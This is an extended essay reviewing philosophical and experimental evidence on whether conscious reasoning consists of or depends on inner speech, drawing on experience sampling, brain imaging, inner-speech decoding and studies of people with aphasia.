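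If people with almost no inner speech did as well as everyone else in silence, and reported conscious steps that involved no words, that would count heavily against both the identity claim and Munroe's argument. If they fell behind in silence but caught up when they talked or wrote, that would support the dependence claim much more directly than the rhyming results do, because the problems would not be about words. If they did worse in every condition, the cause would more likely be a general difference in reasoning ability.

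Finding the participants would take the most time. At seven hours of DES interviews per person, two groups of 190 would need about 2,660 hours. Two groups of 48 would need about 670 hours but could rule out only large differences. However, each person would work under all three conditions, so researchers could focus on how much each person gains from talking or writing. That comparison would need fewer participants because stable differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

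## Telling absent inner speech from unnoticed inner speech

Suppose someone solved such problems in silence and reported no words at any step. A defender of the identity claim could reply that this person had inner speech but failed to report it. The words may have been too faint to notice, too condensed to recognise as speech, or forgotten before she could report them.

### Faint, condensed and forgotten words

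Psychologists had a similar dispute about mental images a century ago. Trained observers in Würzburg, Germany, described thoughts that seemed to contain no images. Researchers in Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell maintained that a well-trained observer could always find at least a faint image by looking hard enough. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) reports that the two sides argued for decades without agreeing, and that this helped to discredit introspection.

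The philosophers Charles Siewert and William Robinson later disagreed about words in much the same way. Siewert was crossing a restaurant to pay his bill when it struck him that his preoccupation with his book made the world seem full of examples of its topic, much as becoming a parent had made it seem full of babies. The thought takes two long sentences to write down, but he had it in a couple of moments and noticed no words. Robinson believes he has had similar experiences, but he thinks they contain a few silent "key words", perhaps a vague diagram or picture, and a feeling of having thought of something interesting.

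Some DES samples make Robinson's view more plausible. Hurlburt and colleagues describe people who inwardly say that they would like a bagel with cream cheese, but with a gap in the rhythm where the word "bagel" belongs. A few people have the sense of speaking inwardly, and generally know what they are saying, but experience no words. If inner speech can still feel like speech when no words are experienced, perhaps it can also occur without that feeling and be mistaken for wordless thought.

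Reports alone cannot rule out unnoticed inner speech, because a person with extremely faint words and a person with none would both say that there were no words. Asking them to look harder would not help much, because they might create words by searching for them as well as find words they had missed. Hurlburt and Akhter raise this objection to Carruthers's 1996 method of introspecting during or just after a complete thought. A person using it first has to decide whether the thought is complete, and she probably decides in words. Hurlburt and Akhter consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell an extremely faint image from an absent one, so DES interviewers ask only about what is readily apparent to the person.

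### What the defence costs

The identity claim is about conscious reasoning, so faint words support it only if they are conscious. People may be conscious of things they don't notice, such as a fridge's hum that they notice only when it stops. But someone who reports a wordless thought has noticed the thought and can say what it was. If the thought consisted of words, it would be strange for her to notice the thought but miss the words. If the words were unconscious, they were not inner speech, since inner speech is an experience. She might still have needed language to reason, as Gauker believes, but that would support only the dependence claim.

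If the defender says that nobody noticed the inner speech because it was condensed, a different difficulty arises, since the shorter the speech is, the less of the reasoning it can contain. Suppose the woman deciding about the party inwardly said only "Henry". The name alone does not settle whether she expected to see him, hoped to or dreaded it, yet she knows which it was. Something besides the word must make up the rest of the thought, so her reasoning did not consist of inner speech alone.

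Someone who holds that conscious reasoning is verbal concedes less by saying that people forget the words, because forgotten words may have been fully conscious. People often remember the gist of a conversation but forget the wording. But DES participants who report wordless thoughts at some beeps confidently report exact words at others, so the forgetting would have to be selective. Researchers could measure how quickly people forget silent words by asking them to say set sentences inwardly, interrupting them after different delays and asking for the last words. If people could nearly always repeat words from a second earlier, forgetting would be a poor explanation for wordless reports.

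### Wondering about a car or a truck

Hurlburt and Akhter's best-known example of unsymbolized thinking comes from a woman they call Abigail. Her friend Julio is giving her a ride that afternoon, and at the beep she is wondering whether he will drive his car or his pickup truck. She is not saying or hearing "Julio", "car" or "truck", and she is not picturing him or either vehicle. She is simply wondering, and cannot say any more about how she does it.

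The content of an unsymbolized thought is quite specific. Replying to a critic in *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) deny that people who have such thoughts know only the topic of their thinking. Abigail, for example, was wondering which of two vehicles Julio would bring, not just thinking about the truck.

Other examples look more like reasoning. Charlene, who was planning a statistics lecture, was choosing between census figures and data she had made up. The census figures were real, but they might take too long to explain. She was weighing these points at the beep, with no words or images. If her report is right, part of a conscious decision took place without inner speech, though one beep cannot show whether words came just before or after.

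Hurlburt and Akhter take such reports at face value and regard unsymbolized thinking as a distinct kind of conscious experience, as common as inner speech. They distinguish it from a hunch and from a sentence that has yet to form. An unsymbolized thought usually seems to be present all at once, whereas a silent sentence takes time to unfold.

An interview with a participant, Evelyn, somewhat supports this view. She had been watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper it was than her cable company. Over a few minutes she worded the thought in four different ways with the same meaning, whereas people who have been speaking inwardly usually learn to report the exact words and stick to them. The interviewer also gave Evelyn several chances to say that she had been thinking in words or pictures, or paying attention to the coffee mug in her hand. She declined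 them all, though she looked helpless, as if she knew her answer sounded odd.

That helplessness could also weaken the evidence. Hurlburt and Akhter acknowledge that when a participant is struggling to describe something, an interviewer may unintentionally lead her towards reporting unsymbolized thinking.

They make no claim about the processes behind the experience, and they accept that all thinking might be in words at some level people do not experience. Their reading therefore conflicts with the identity claim but not with the dependence claim.

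### A sentence that stops early

In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept the experience as reported and try to explain it. Like Vicente and Jorba, they suggest the brain starts to prepare a silent sentence but stops before working out how the words sound, so only the predicted meaning becomes conscious. On this account, Abigail's thought was a sentence without sound or articulation.

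The main evidence is how easily people put these seemingly wordless thoughts into words, and how particular they can be about the wording. A participant called Dorothy was dragging her feet down a hall and thinking, without experiencing any words, that it sounded like an old lady. She felt that "it sounds like an old lady" captured the thought better than "I sound like an old lady". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique argue that a thought with such a precise structure has probably already been put into the grammar of the thinker's own language.

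Dorothy may prefer one sentence for its meaning rather than its grammar, since one is about a noise and the other is about her. If she had a non-verbal thought about the noise, she would choose the sentence that fitted it. Evelyn's shifting descriptions also suggest that the grammar is not always fixed. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique reply that people choose among only a few similar wordings, but they concede that they cannot rule out a separate language of thought.

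A comparison of languages would be a better test. English speakers say that someone "drove back", while Spanish speakers say *volvió conduciendo*, "came back driving". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique cite research suggesting that speakers of both languages understand and remember movements in much the same way unless they have to describe them. If a wordless thought is an unfinished sentence, an English speaker's should resemble "drove back" and a Spanish speaker's "came back driving". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique knew of no evidence of this difference, which would be hard to detect because participants have to report their thoughts in one language or the other.

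The account also fits some reports less easily, such as those of participants who say that an unsymbolized thought seems "almost" seen. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest that in these cases the brain started to produce an image, rather than a sentence, and then stopped. That is reasonable, but it means that unsymbolized thinking does not always depend on language, even on their theory.

### A quick guess about oneself

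Carruthers denied in 1996 that these thoughts are conscious. His example was Diane, one of Hurlburt's participants, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering whether to buy it, thinking that she seldom ate breakfast and might waste it, and considering the cost, all without words. Carruthers pointed out that an observer who knew her habits and saw her looking at the price would have guessed the same thoughts. He proposed that Diane had made such a guess about herself and mistaken it for an observation. He wrote that people interpret themselves "extremely swiftly, and without self-awareness of what they are doing".

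He based this on a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of the experiments, people choosing among identical items tended to pick those on the right, but said they chose the item for its quality. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), which sets out Carruthers's later view, adds experiments in which small changes in context shift what people say about their current attitudes.

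The experiment with identical items shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something. Diane reported what she was thinking rather than why she chose, so she might have been right even if the price didn't influence her decision.

Hurlburt and Akhter reply that Carruthers's argument would apply equally to reports of inner speech. A person who believes that thinking is talking might, after having a thought, quickly conclude that she was talking to herself. They think this explains many first-day reports. It is harder to see why someone who believed wordless thoughts were impossible would guess that she had just had one. Diane could have said she felt uneasy about the price, which would have been just as plausible and less strange.

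This is a good reply for participants like Evelyn, who found their own reports baffling, but it does not work for those who, as Hurlburt and Akhter mention, report wordless thoughts comfortably. After several interviews, participants have also learned that Hurlburt accepts such reports, so a wordless thought may no longer seem an unlikely answer.

Hurlburt (2009) adds that participants behave differently when they have inferred something. Those who first report an attitude often withdraw the report and come to see the attitude as mere background. Participants do not withdraw reports of unsymbolized thoughts in the same way.

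It is also unclear what Diane would have been interpreting. In Carruthers's later view, people learn what they are thinking largely by interpreting their inner speech and images. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, argues that unsymbolized thinking and reports of little or no inner speech are problems for the view that people discover their thoughts from their silent words. Without words or images, Diane would have had only her situation and behaviour to interpret. Those might be enough to infer a thought about the cereal, but they would be a poor basis for inferring a thought like Siewert's comparison of a book with parenthood.

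### Separating the three readings

| | What the person experienced | What the language system did | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurlburt and Akhter | A definite thought without words | Left open | Reports that change with cues given after the beep |
| Vicente and Martínez-Manrique | The meaning of an unfinished sentence | Prepared a sentence but not its sound | The same kind of thought in someone whose language system was not working |
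| Carruthers in 1996 | No conscious thought, followed by a guess | Left open | Accurate reports of thoughts that nobody could have guessed from the situation |

Hurlburt and Akhter describe an experience, and Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose a cause for it, so both accounts could be right. Only Carruthers disagrees with the others about the experience itself.

Researchers could test Carruthers's reading by changing the situation between the beep and the report. They might have people choose between two products on a screen, sound a beep, and then reveal a price. If people work out their thoughts afterwards, some should report having thought about that price. If they observe their thoughts, they should seldom make this mistake. The experiment should include people who report inner speech, to check whether their reports are harder to influence.

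Testing Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's reading, or testing for unnoticed inner speech in general, requires some measure of what the language system is doing, and researchers have tried several.

### Random beeps in a brain scanner

In *Inner experience in the scanner*, Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues (2014) combined DES with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They report on one of five participants, an 18-year-old they call Lara. After four rounds of sampling in everyday life, she spent nine 25-minute sessions in the scanner. Her only task was to note her experience at each of four beeps per session. Hurlburt interviewed her after every session and classified all 36 samples before anyone analysed the scans.

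In the eight samples that included inner speaking, Lara had more activity in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain that helps produce speech. The same region was more active when she spoke inwardly than when she heard her own voice in her mind. This match with a measurement that neither she nor Hurlburt had seen is better evidence for her reports than another interview would be.

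The study could not test unsymbolized thinking, because Lara reported only one such thought in the scanner. Someone who has such thoughts at a quarter of beeps would provide about nine in the same number of sessions. If Vicente and Martínez-Manrique are right, brain activity at those nine moments should resemble activity during inner speaking in areas that handle meaning and grammar, but not in areas that handle sound.

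The frontal activity looks less dependable in an analysis of all five participants. In *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016) compared spontaneous inner speech with the kind most experiments use, in which people silently say a word such as "elephant" on request. They measured activity in the left frontal region and in Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first processes sound.

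| | Left frontal region | Heschl's gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Silent words on request | More active (*p* = 0.04) | Less active (*p* = 0.04) |
| Spontaneous inner speaking | No reliable change (*p* = 0.86) | More active (*p* = 0.013) |

The reversal in Heschl's gyrus occurred in all five people. Inner speaking was present in 52 of 180 samples, and the result was similar when the researchers used only the 20 samples in which it clearly dominated. The frontal activity during requested speech may partly reflect reading and following the request. With only five people, however, the study could have missed a real frontal change in spontaneous speech. Lara's analysis also looked for active clusters within the region, whereas the group analysis used the region as a whole.

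The disagreement matters for finding unnoticed inner speech with a scanner. Activity in the left frontal region would not show that someone was speaking inwardly, because the region also helps to plan other complex actions. A lack of activity there would not rule it out, since the five participants showed no reliable increase even when they reported inner speech.

Absence was also harder to establish than presence. According to the interviews, 128 of the 180 samples had no inner speaking, but three researchers who rated the samples independently were all confident of its absence in only 85. If those 85 were all among the 128, at least one rater had some doubt about the other 43, a third of them. The participants had already had several days of training, so more training would probably not have made their experience easier to classify.

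All five participants had some spontaneous inner speech, and Hurlburt and colleagues say that their results cannot show how the brains of people who rarely or never have it respond. In 2016 they knew of no research on such people. If these people reported wordless thoughts while their brains showed the activity pattern of spontaneous inner speech, that would give some support to the defence that their inner speech goes unnoticed. If the pattern were absent, unnoticed speech would be less likely, but only if the same people showed the pattern when they did report words. Otherwise, their brains might produce inner speech in a different way.

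### Decoding words nobody asked for

Electrodes in the brain can pick up much more detail than a scanner. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. When three of them silently said sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, a computer decoded the sentences in real time and got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong.

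The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not requested. One participant, T12, saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them briefly and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people would silently repeat "up, right, up". A decoder using activity from an area involved in speech identified the direction T12 was remembering in each of the three positions with better than chance accuracy.

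T12 might have been planning hand movements instead, so the researchers added two comparisons. The decoder did no better than chance with a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words. It also failed when T12 copied a shape made of three lines, which required a similar series of movements but was easier to remember as a picture. The researchers then told T12 to remember the arrows either in words or as a picture. T12 recalled them perfectly both ways, but the speech area carried more information about the arrows when T12 used words.

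This is good evidence that the decoder was picking up words. It also shows that T12 could remember a sequence equally well with a visual strategy. Another participant, T16, showed a similar but weaker effect, and only while making the movements.

Two participants also counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions about how to count. The numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the participants counted. A decoder with a large general vocabulary produced an average of two number words when T16 counted and fewer than one when T15 did, compared with almost none when they silently said ordinary sentences. When the researchers asked participants to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

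These results suggest that people can use silent words without instructions when they count, a serial task in which each number depends on the one before. They do not show whether the participants noticed the words, because the pattern of activity that a decoder matches to a word might be present whether or not the person experiences anything. Finding a word in the speech area also doesn't prove that someone is silently saying it, since some of the same areas respond to words that a person hears or reads. For T16, the decoder identified heard words 92% of the time.

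Kunz and colleagues did not set out to study people who report no inner speech, but researchers could in principle test such a person. Even if she could not speak silently on request, they could train a decoder on her attempts to speak aloud, because decoders trained only on such attempts also did better than chance on inner speech. They would then record her brain activity while she solved a problem and reported wordless steps. She would already need to have electrodes for medical reasons, so the study would include one or two people at best.

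If the decoder found the right words in the right order, that would support the dependence claim. It would support the identity claim less, because its defenders would still have to show that the words were conscious. If the decoder found nothing, that would be evidence against a silent sentence whose sound the brain had prepared. It would not be evidence against the view of Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, who think the brain stops before preparing the sound, because a sentence left at that stage might never reach the motor cortex.

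### Loud and soft inner speech

A decoder might also find nothing because the words were too faint. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, tested whether brain activity depends on how loud inner speech seems. Eight people in a scanner silently repeated syllables such as "ba" once a second in 12-second blocks, using either a loud or a soft inner voice. Each person completed 60 loud blocks and 60 soft ones. Loud inner speech came with more activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to start and organise movements, including speech. It also came with less activity in part of Heschl's gyrus.

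Faint inner speech may leave only a weak signal, and the faintest may leave none that a scanner could detect. Researchers looking for unnoticed speech would first need to establish how faint a signal their equipment can detect. They could ask each person to speak inwardly as softly as possible and check whether the equipment picks it up. If it does, a failure to find speech during reasoning would rule out anything louder than that.

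The result is weak. None of the differences would have remained significant after correcting for the number of brain locations tested, and an analysis that allowed for variation between people found nothing significant. The findings therefore describe these eight people and may not apply to anyone else. The symbol that set the pace flashed once a second, and a regular rhythm can activate the supplementary motor area by itself, though the symbol flashed in both the loud and soft blocks. One participant reported rarely using inner speech in daily life, but Cohen and Zhang do not analyse that person separately.

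Another method can detect a silent syllable by its effect on the brain's response to sound. In *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* (2025), Whitford, Spencer and colleagues asked 129 students to silently say "ba" or "bi" at the exact moment they heard one of those syllables, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. An early part of the brain's response to the sound was smaller when the silent and heard syllables matched, and a slightly later part was smaller when they differed. The silent syllable seems to lead the brain to expect a particular sound, as speaking aloud does.

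After each trial, participants rated how well they had followed the instruction, and the researchers discarded trials rated below four out of five. That makes sense for studying inner speech that people notice. To look for unnoticed speech, researchers could keep those trials and recruit people who say they cannot speak silently. If such a person tried to say "ba" silently, reported that nothing happened, and still responded differently to "ba" and "bi", she might have produced the syllable without noticing. Researchers would have to rule out that she was only expecting "ba" or paying attention to it.

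### Occupying the speech system

Brain recordings can suggest that words are present but not whether the person needs them, which verbal interference tests more directly. People do a task while repeating a word aloud, and again while doing something non-verbal that is about as demanding, such as tapping a foot. If repeating the word hurts their performance more, they were probably using the speech system for the task. The method does not require them to have noticed this.

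*Verbal interference paradigms*, a 2023 systematic review by Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan, covers 101 studies that included a control task. The reviewers conclude that silent language probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names, remind themselves what to do next, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people combine different kinds of information, the role Carruthers proposed for it in 2002.

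Unlike brain recording, verbal interference has already been tested on people who report no inner voice. In a preliminary rhyming study by Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues, occupying the speech system impaired performance less in people without auditory imagery than in people with typical imagery. If the people without auditory imagery had been silently saying the words without noticing, the interference should have impaired them just as much. This result counts against unnoticed articulation in that task, but the group without an inner voice was small, and the result does not rule out some other representation of sound.

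The same comparison would be more informative with problems that take several steps. If verbal interference impaired people who reported no inner speech as much as everyone else, they would probably be using the speech system without noticing. If it impaired only people who reported inner speech, both groups' reports would look accurate, and some people would be reasoning without inner speech. If it impaired neither group, even people with inner speech might not need it for those problems.

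That last conclusion would depend on whether repeating a word stops inner speech. Andrea, the nursing student in Hurlburt's study, inwardly said one sentence while saying another aloud, so some people may be able to reason in words while repeating "Monday". Researchers could check this by sounding a beep at random moments while trained participants repeat the word, then asking whether they were also saying anything to themselves.

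## Testing whether step-by-step reasoning needs language

Repeating "Monday" aloud might stop a person from talking silently to herself, but she would still have her language. Kean, Fung and colleagues point out in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026) that repeating words or syllables mostly occupies brain areas for pronouncing and perceiving speech. Theories that give language a role in thinking are usually about vocabulary and grammar, which other brain areas process.

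People who report no inner speech still have language, and might reason with Gauker's soundless words or with unfinished silent sentences. To test the dependence claim, researchers need people who have lost language itself. In a passage that Zimmer (2024) quotes in the New York Times, the linguist Noam Chomsky predicted that a severe deficit of language would mean a severe deficit of thought.

### Arithmetic without grammar

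In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., aged 56 to 59, who had severe aphasia (loss of language) after large injuries to the left side of the brain. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics.

All three still understood many single words. When they heard a word and picked the matching picture, each was right at least 60 times out of 66. But they had lost most of their grammar. In one test, they heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. None of them scored better than chance.

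The order of terms can also change the meaning of an arithmetic expression. The men had to subtract 13 from 59 in one problem and 59 from 13 in another, and they seldom confused the two.

| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences matched to the right picture, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences matched to the right picture, out of 100 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
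| Pictures named aloud, out of 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition, out of 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction, out of 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication, out of 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division, out of 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in either order, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Problems with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket problems most resemble the shopper's sum at the checkout, because one step uses the result of another. To solve 36 ÷ (3 × 2), a person has to multiply first, then divide 36 by the result, which gives 6. Someone who works from left to right gets 24. The men solved between 67% and 81% of these problems. Only seven of their 52 wrong answers came from working left to right, so they nearly always respected the order of the steps. Varley and colleagues report no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many mistakes men of that age would normally make.

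The men might still have calculated in silent number words. Varley and colleagues think this unlikely for S.A. and S.O., who handled number words badly. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46% of the time. S.O. wrote the correct number word for a group of counters only 14% of the time. Calculating in words should have led them to make far more calculation errors. The argument is weaker for P.R., who could say how many counters there were 95% of the time, though he did it by counting up from one.

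All three men were good with Arabic numerals, and Varley and colleagues let them write down intermediate steps, so they reasoned with symbols on paper, as Clark's notebook user does. Their results are strong evidence that a chain of calculations does not need grammar, and the results from two of them are strong evidence that it does not need number words either. But they do not show that anyone can do long calculations without symbols, so the dependence claim could still be true if written numerals count as language.

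### Rules, causes and beliefs

S.A. has worked with researchers for more than three decades. Kean and colleagues studied him at 78, along with another man, G.S., who was 50. Both had severe trouble with grammar and scored at or near chance on several grammar tests.

In one task, the men saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to work out the rule. For example, the list 5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7. They then applied their guess to a new list, found out whether it was right and tried again if it was wrong. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from 40 people of similar age without brain damage. In the other task, they chose the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

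Using shapes partly answers the objection about numerals, since the shapes are not symbols in any language. However, the pattern stays on the page while the person thinks, so they have less to hold in mind than in mental arithmetic.

The dependence claim is about conscious reasoning, and a correct answer does not prove that the steps behind it were conscious. People with severe aphasia can't easily describe their thoughts. But G.S. drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found, including one for reversing a list. He was evidently aware of that rule, at least by the time he drew it.

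Researchers have found similar results in less mathematical reasoning. Kean and colleagues cite a case study from 2000 in which Varley and the psychologist Michael Siegal found that a man with severe grammatical impairment could still reason about causes. Varley (2009), in *Science without grammar*, examines whether people with this kind of aphasia can form, test and revise a hypothesis, as scientists do and as the task with number lists requires.

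Reasoning about other people's beliefs is a harder test of the claim that reasoning can do without grammar, because the sentences that describe such beliefs have one clause inside another. Suppose Ann leaves her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them while she is out. To predict where Ann will look, one has to keep her false belief separate from the facts. A second-order problem involves a belief about a belief, such as what Ben thinks Ann believes. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) studied PH, a patient who had trouble with these embedded clauses. PH nonetheless performed almost perfectly on first-order problems and could also solve second-order ones.

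This challenges Bermúdez's view that people need sentences to think consciously about thoughts. He could reply that predicting where Ann will look is different from judging whether one of her beliefs supports another. Nobody seems to have tested PH on the second kind of problem.

### Patients who lose the meanings of words

The patients described so far had lost grammar but kept much of their understanding of single words. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, searched their large patient datasets for anyone who had lost word meanings but could still reason well, and found no clear case.

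Baldo and colleagues gave the patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and switch when the rule changes. About 70% of the patients, none of whom had a severe language impairment, completed at least two of the six categories. Everyone with Wernicke's aphasia, in which people often speak fluently but understand little, completed one category or none. In a second test, patients put pictures in order to make a story. One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70%, which the researchers class as moderately impaired, and the other three were among the ten lowest scorers.

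Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar did well on both tests, so Baldo and colleagues agree with Varley that reasoning does not depend on grammar. Their results suggest that reasoning might depend on words and their meanings. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* reviews earlier studies in which Baldo's group found that stroke patients with poorer comprehension and naming also did worse on card sorting and pattern puzzles. Aphasic patients had particular trouble with puzzles that required more than matching shapes.

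Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke large enough to destroy the meanings of words is likely to damage neighbouring areas that help with reasoning. Degenerative disease can have the same effect. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of 14 people who had a progressive form of aphasia with 28 healthy people. Calculation was the most impaired of the numerical abilities tested. The patients' overall numerical performance was still worse after the researchers adjusted for language scores, so poor language did not fully explain the gap. Patients who understand very little language may also fail a test because they have not understood what to do.

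A correlation across patients is therefore weak evidence that reasoning needs language, and one clear exception would refute the claim. S.A. and G.S. are exceptions to the claim that reasoning needs grammar. S.A. is a less convincing exception to the claim that it needs words. In 2005 he could tell whether two written words had similar meanings about 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so he had some vocabulary left to think with.

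But he had great difficulty producing words. He could not name any of 60 pictures aloud, though he wrote the names of 24. S.O. could not name any, aloud or in writing. A person has to come up with words to use them silently as steps in reasoning, and these men seldom could. Their performance therefore also counts against the identity claim. This evidence would be stronger if anyone knew what they experienced, since a person who cannot say a word may still hear it inwardly.

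### The language network during logical inference

Even the clearest patient case shows only that a person *can* reason without much language. S.A. has had decades to develop other ways of solving problems, and someone with an intact brain might still rely on words. Brain imaging can help by showing whether healthy people's language areas become more active when they reason.

Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, scanned the brains of 15 people as they judged whether logical and linguistic arguments were valid. The logical arguments depended on words such as "if" and "or". For example, "If both X and Z then not Y" implies that if Y, then either not X or not Z. The linguistic arguments depended on who did what to whom, such as whether "It was X that Y saw Z take" means the same as "Z was seen by Y taking X". At other times,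 participants judged only whether the sentences were grammatical. Monti and colleagues subtracted brain activity during the grammar judgments from activity during the validity judgments, hoping to remove the effect of reading and leave the effect of reasoning.

The remaining activity differed between the two kinds of argument. The linguistic inferences activated the classical language areas, including Broca's area at the front of the left hemisphere and Wernicke's area further back. The logical inferences did not activate these areas, but they did activate two other frontal regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction. People were less accurate on the logical arguments (75% against 90%), so the lack of activity in language areas was not because those arguments were easy.

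Imaging can't show whether a brain area is necessary for a task, so *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee et al., 2023) used magnetic pulses to briefly inhibit small areas of the brain. Inhibiting part of Broca's area made people worse at linguistic reasoning but not at deduction. Inhibiting one of the regions linked to deduction seemed to make them worse at deduction but not at linguistic reasoning, though the drop in deductive performance was not statistically significant.

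Kean and colleagues think Monti's comparison did not isolate language areas well enough, because hard judgments about sentences also activate areas that respond to effort of any kind. They located the language network in each person by finding the areas that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, then measured how those areas responded to three reasoning tasks. Of the 29 participants, 17 did the number lists, 17 did the patterns, and 23 did the syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

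Each task had a harder and an easier version. With the number lists, participants worked out a rule in the harder version and applied a rule they had been given in the easier one. The easier syllogisms ran forwards, for example from "large blocks are never yellow" and "this block is large" to "this block isn't yellow". The harder ones ran backwards, from the same rule and the fact that a block is yellow to the conclusion that it isn't large.

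| Comparison | Extra activity in the language network (% signal change) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder against easier syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder against easier patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The syllogism result doesn't rule out that people reasoned in silent sentences. Both versions strongly activated the language network, about as much as ordinary sentences did, because participants had to read them. Harder deduction added no detectable activity there, but if people used silent sentences equally in both versions, the subtraction would have removed that activity.

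In *Logic, language and the brain*, Monti and Osherson accept that language has a role when people first turn the words of a problem into a non-verbal form, but they think it has none in the inference itself. *Seeing inferences*, a 2023 study of deduction without words, notes that part of Broca's area is active while people take in verbal premises, so this first phase may use linguistic representations. A defender of the claim that reasoning depends on language could say that working out the structure of the premises is already much of the reasoning.

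The other two tasks avoid this problem because participants had no sentences to read. While they worked out rules for number lists, their language network was only slightly more active than when they looked at a fixation point, and less active than when they read made-up words. During the pattern task, it was slightly less active than at fixation. However, people staring at a fixation point may be talking to themselves, as Hurlburt's participants sometimes were while resting in a scanner. Activity near that level therefore doesn't rule out an occasional silent word, and Kean and colleagues say that electrodes in the brain might detect brief uses of language that a scanner misses.

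Number lists and patterns instead activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The syllogisms activated a different set, which Kean and others (2026) investigate further in the preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*.

Low activity in the language network counts against both the dependence claim and the identity claim, at least for these puzzles. Reasoning about everyday situations, such as deciding whether to go to a party, may be different, and this is where Frankish thinks people reason in silent sentences. Kean and colleagues say that researchers should extend the work to such situations.

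These results don't show what people reason in, if not English. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a "language of thought", an inner code with its own symbols and rules for combining them, and Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that aphasia research is evidence for it. If this code is separate from the languages people speak, it would not support the claim that reasoning depends on language. Monti and colleagues mention that the code might instead be the same as the "logical form" that some linguists think underlies ordinary sentences, and might be present well outside the brain's language areas. Reasoning would then share some structure with English without needing its words.

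### A bottleneck without words

If people can reason in steps without language, something else must keep the steps in order. Experimental psychologists have studied a likely candidate, a limit that appears when people try to make two quick decisions at once.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, asked people to judge whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and, at almost the same time, whether a tone was high or low. When the second signal comes soon after the first, the second response is late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Sigman and Dehaene explain it by dividing each task into perception, decision and response. Perception and response can overlap with any part of the other task, but the second decision cannot start until the first is over. Measured from the first signal, the second response therefore comes at

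max(perception₁ + decision₁, gap + perception₂) + decision₂ + response₂,

where the gap is the time between the two signals.

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 150 milliseconds, the decision 200 and the response 150. If the tone comes 100 milliseconds after the number, the brain finishes perceiving the tone at 250 milliseconds, but the decision about it has to wait until the decision about the number ends at 350. The response to the tone then comes at 700 milliseconds, instead of 600 without the number task. If the gap is 300 milliseconds, the decision about the number ends before the brain finishes perceiving the tone, so there is no delay.

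Sigman and Dehaene tested this by making different parts of the number task harder. Numbers close to 45 made the decision slower and its timing more variable, and the decision was the part that could not overlap with the tone task. Tapping twice to answer added about a quarter of a second but did not make response times more variable or delay the decision in the tone task.

This partly supports Frankish, who thinks reasoning is serial because people can perform only one action at a time. In these experiments, though, the limit is on choosing responses, and two responses can overlap once a person has chosen them. The limit applies to tones and taps as much as to sentences.

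Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, built a computer model to explain why the brain would be limited to one task at a time. People can follow almost any instruction, such as pressing a left-hand key for a high tone, and a minute later follow the opposite one. The brain can't have a permanent connection for every possible instruction. The model, which contains no words, uses a shared "router" to make temporary connections between groups of neurons that perceive and groups that act. The neurons that set up one task inhibit those that set up another, so the router handles one at a time. This flexibility slows processing, with each step taking between 100 and 500 milliseconds.

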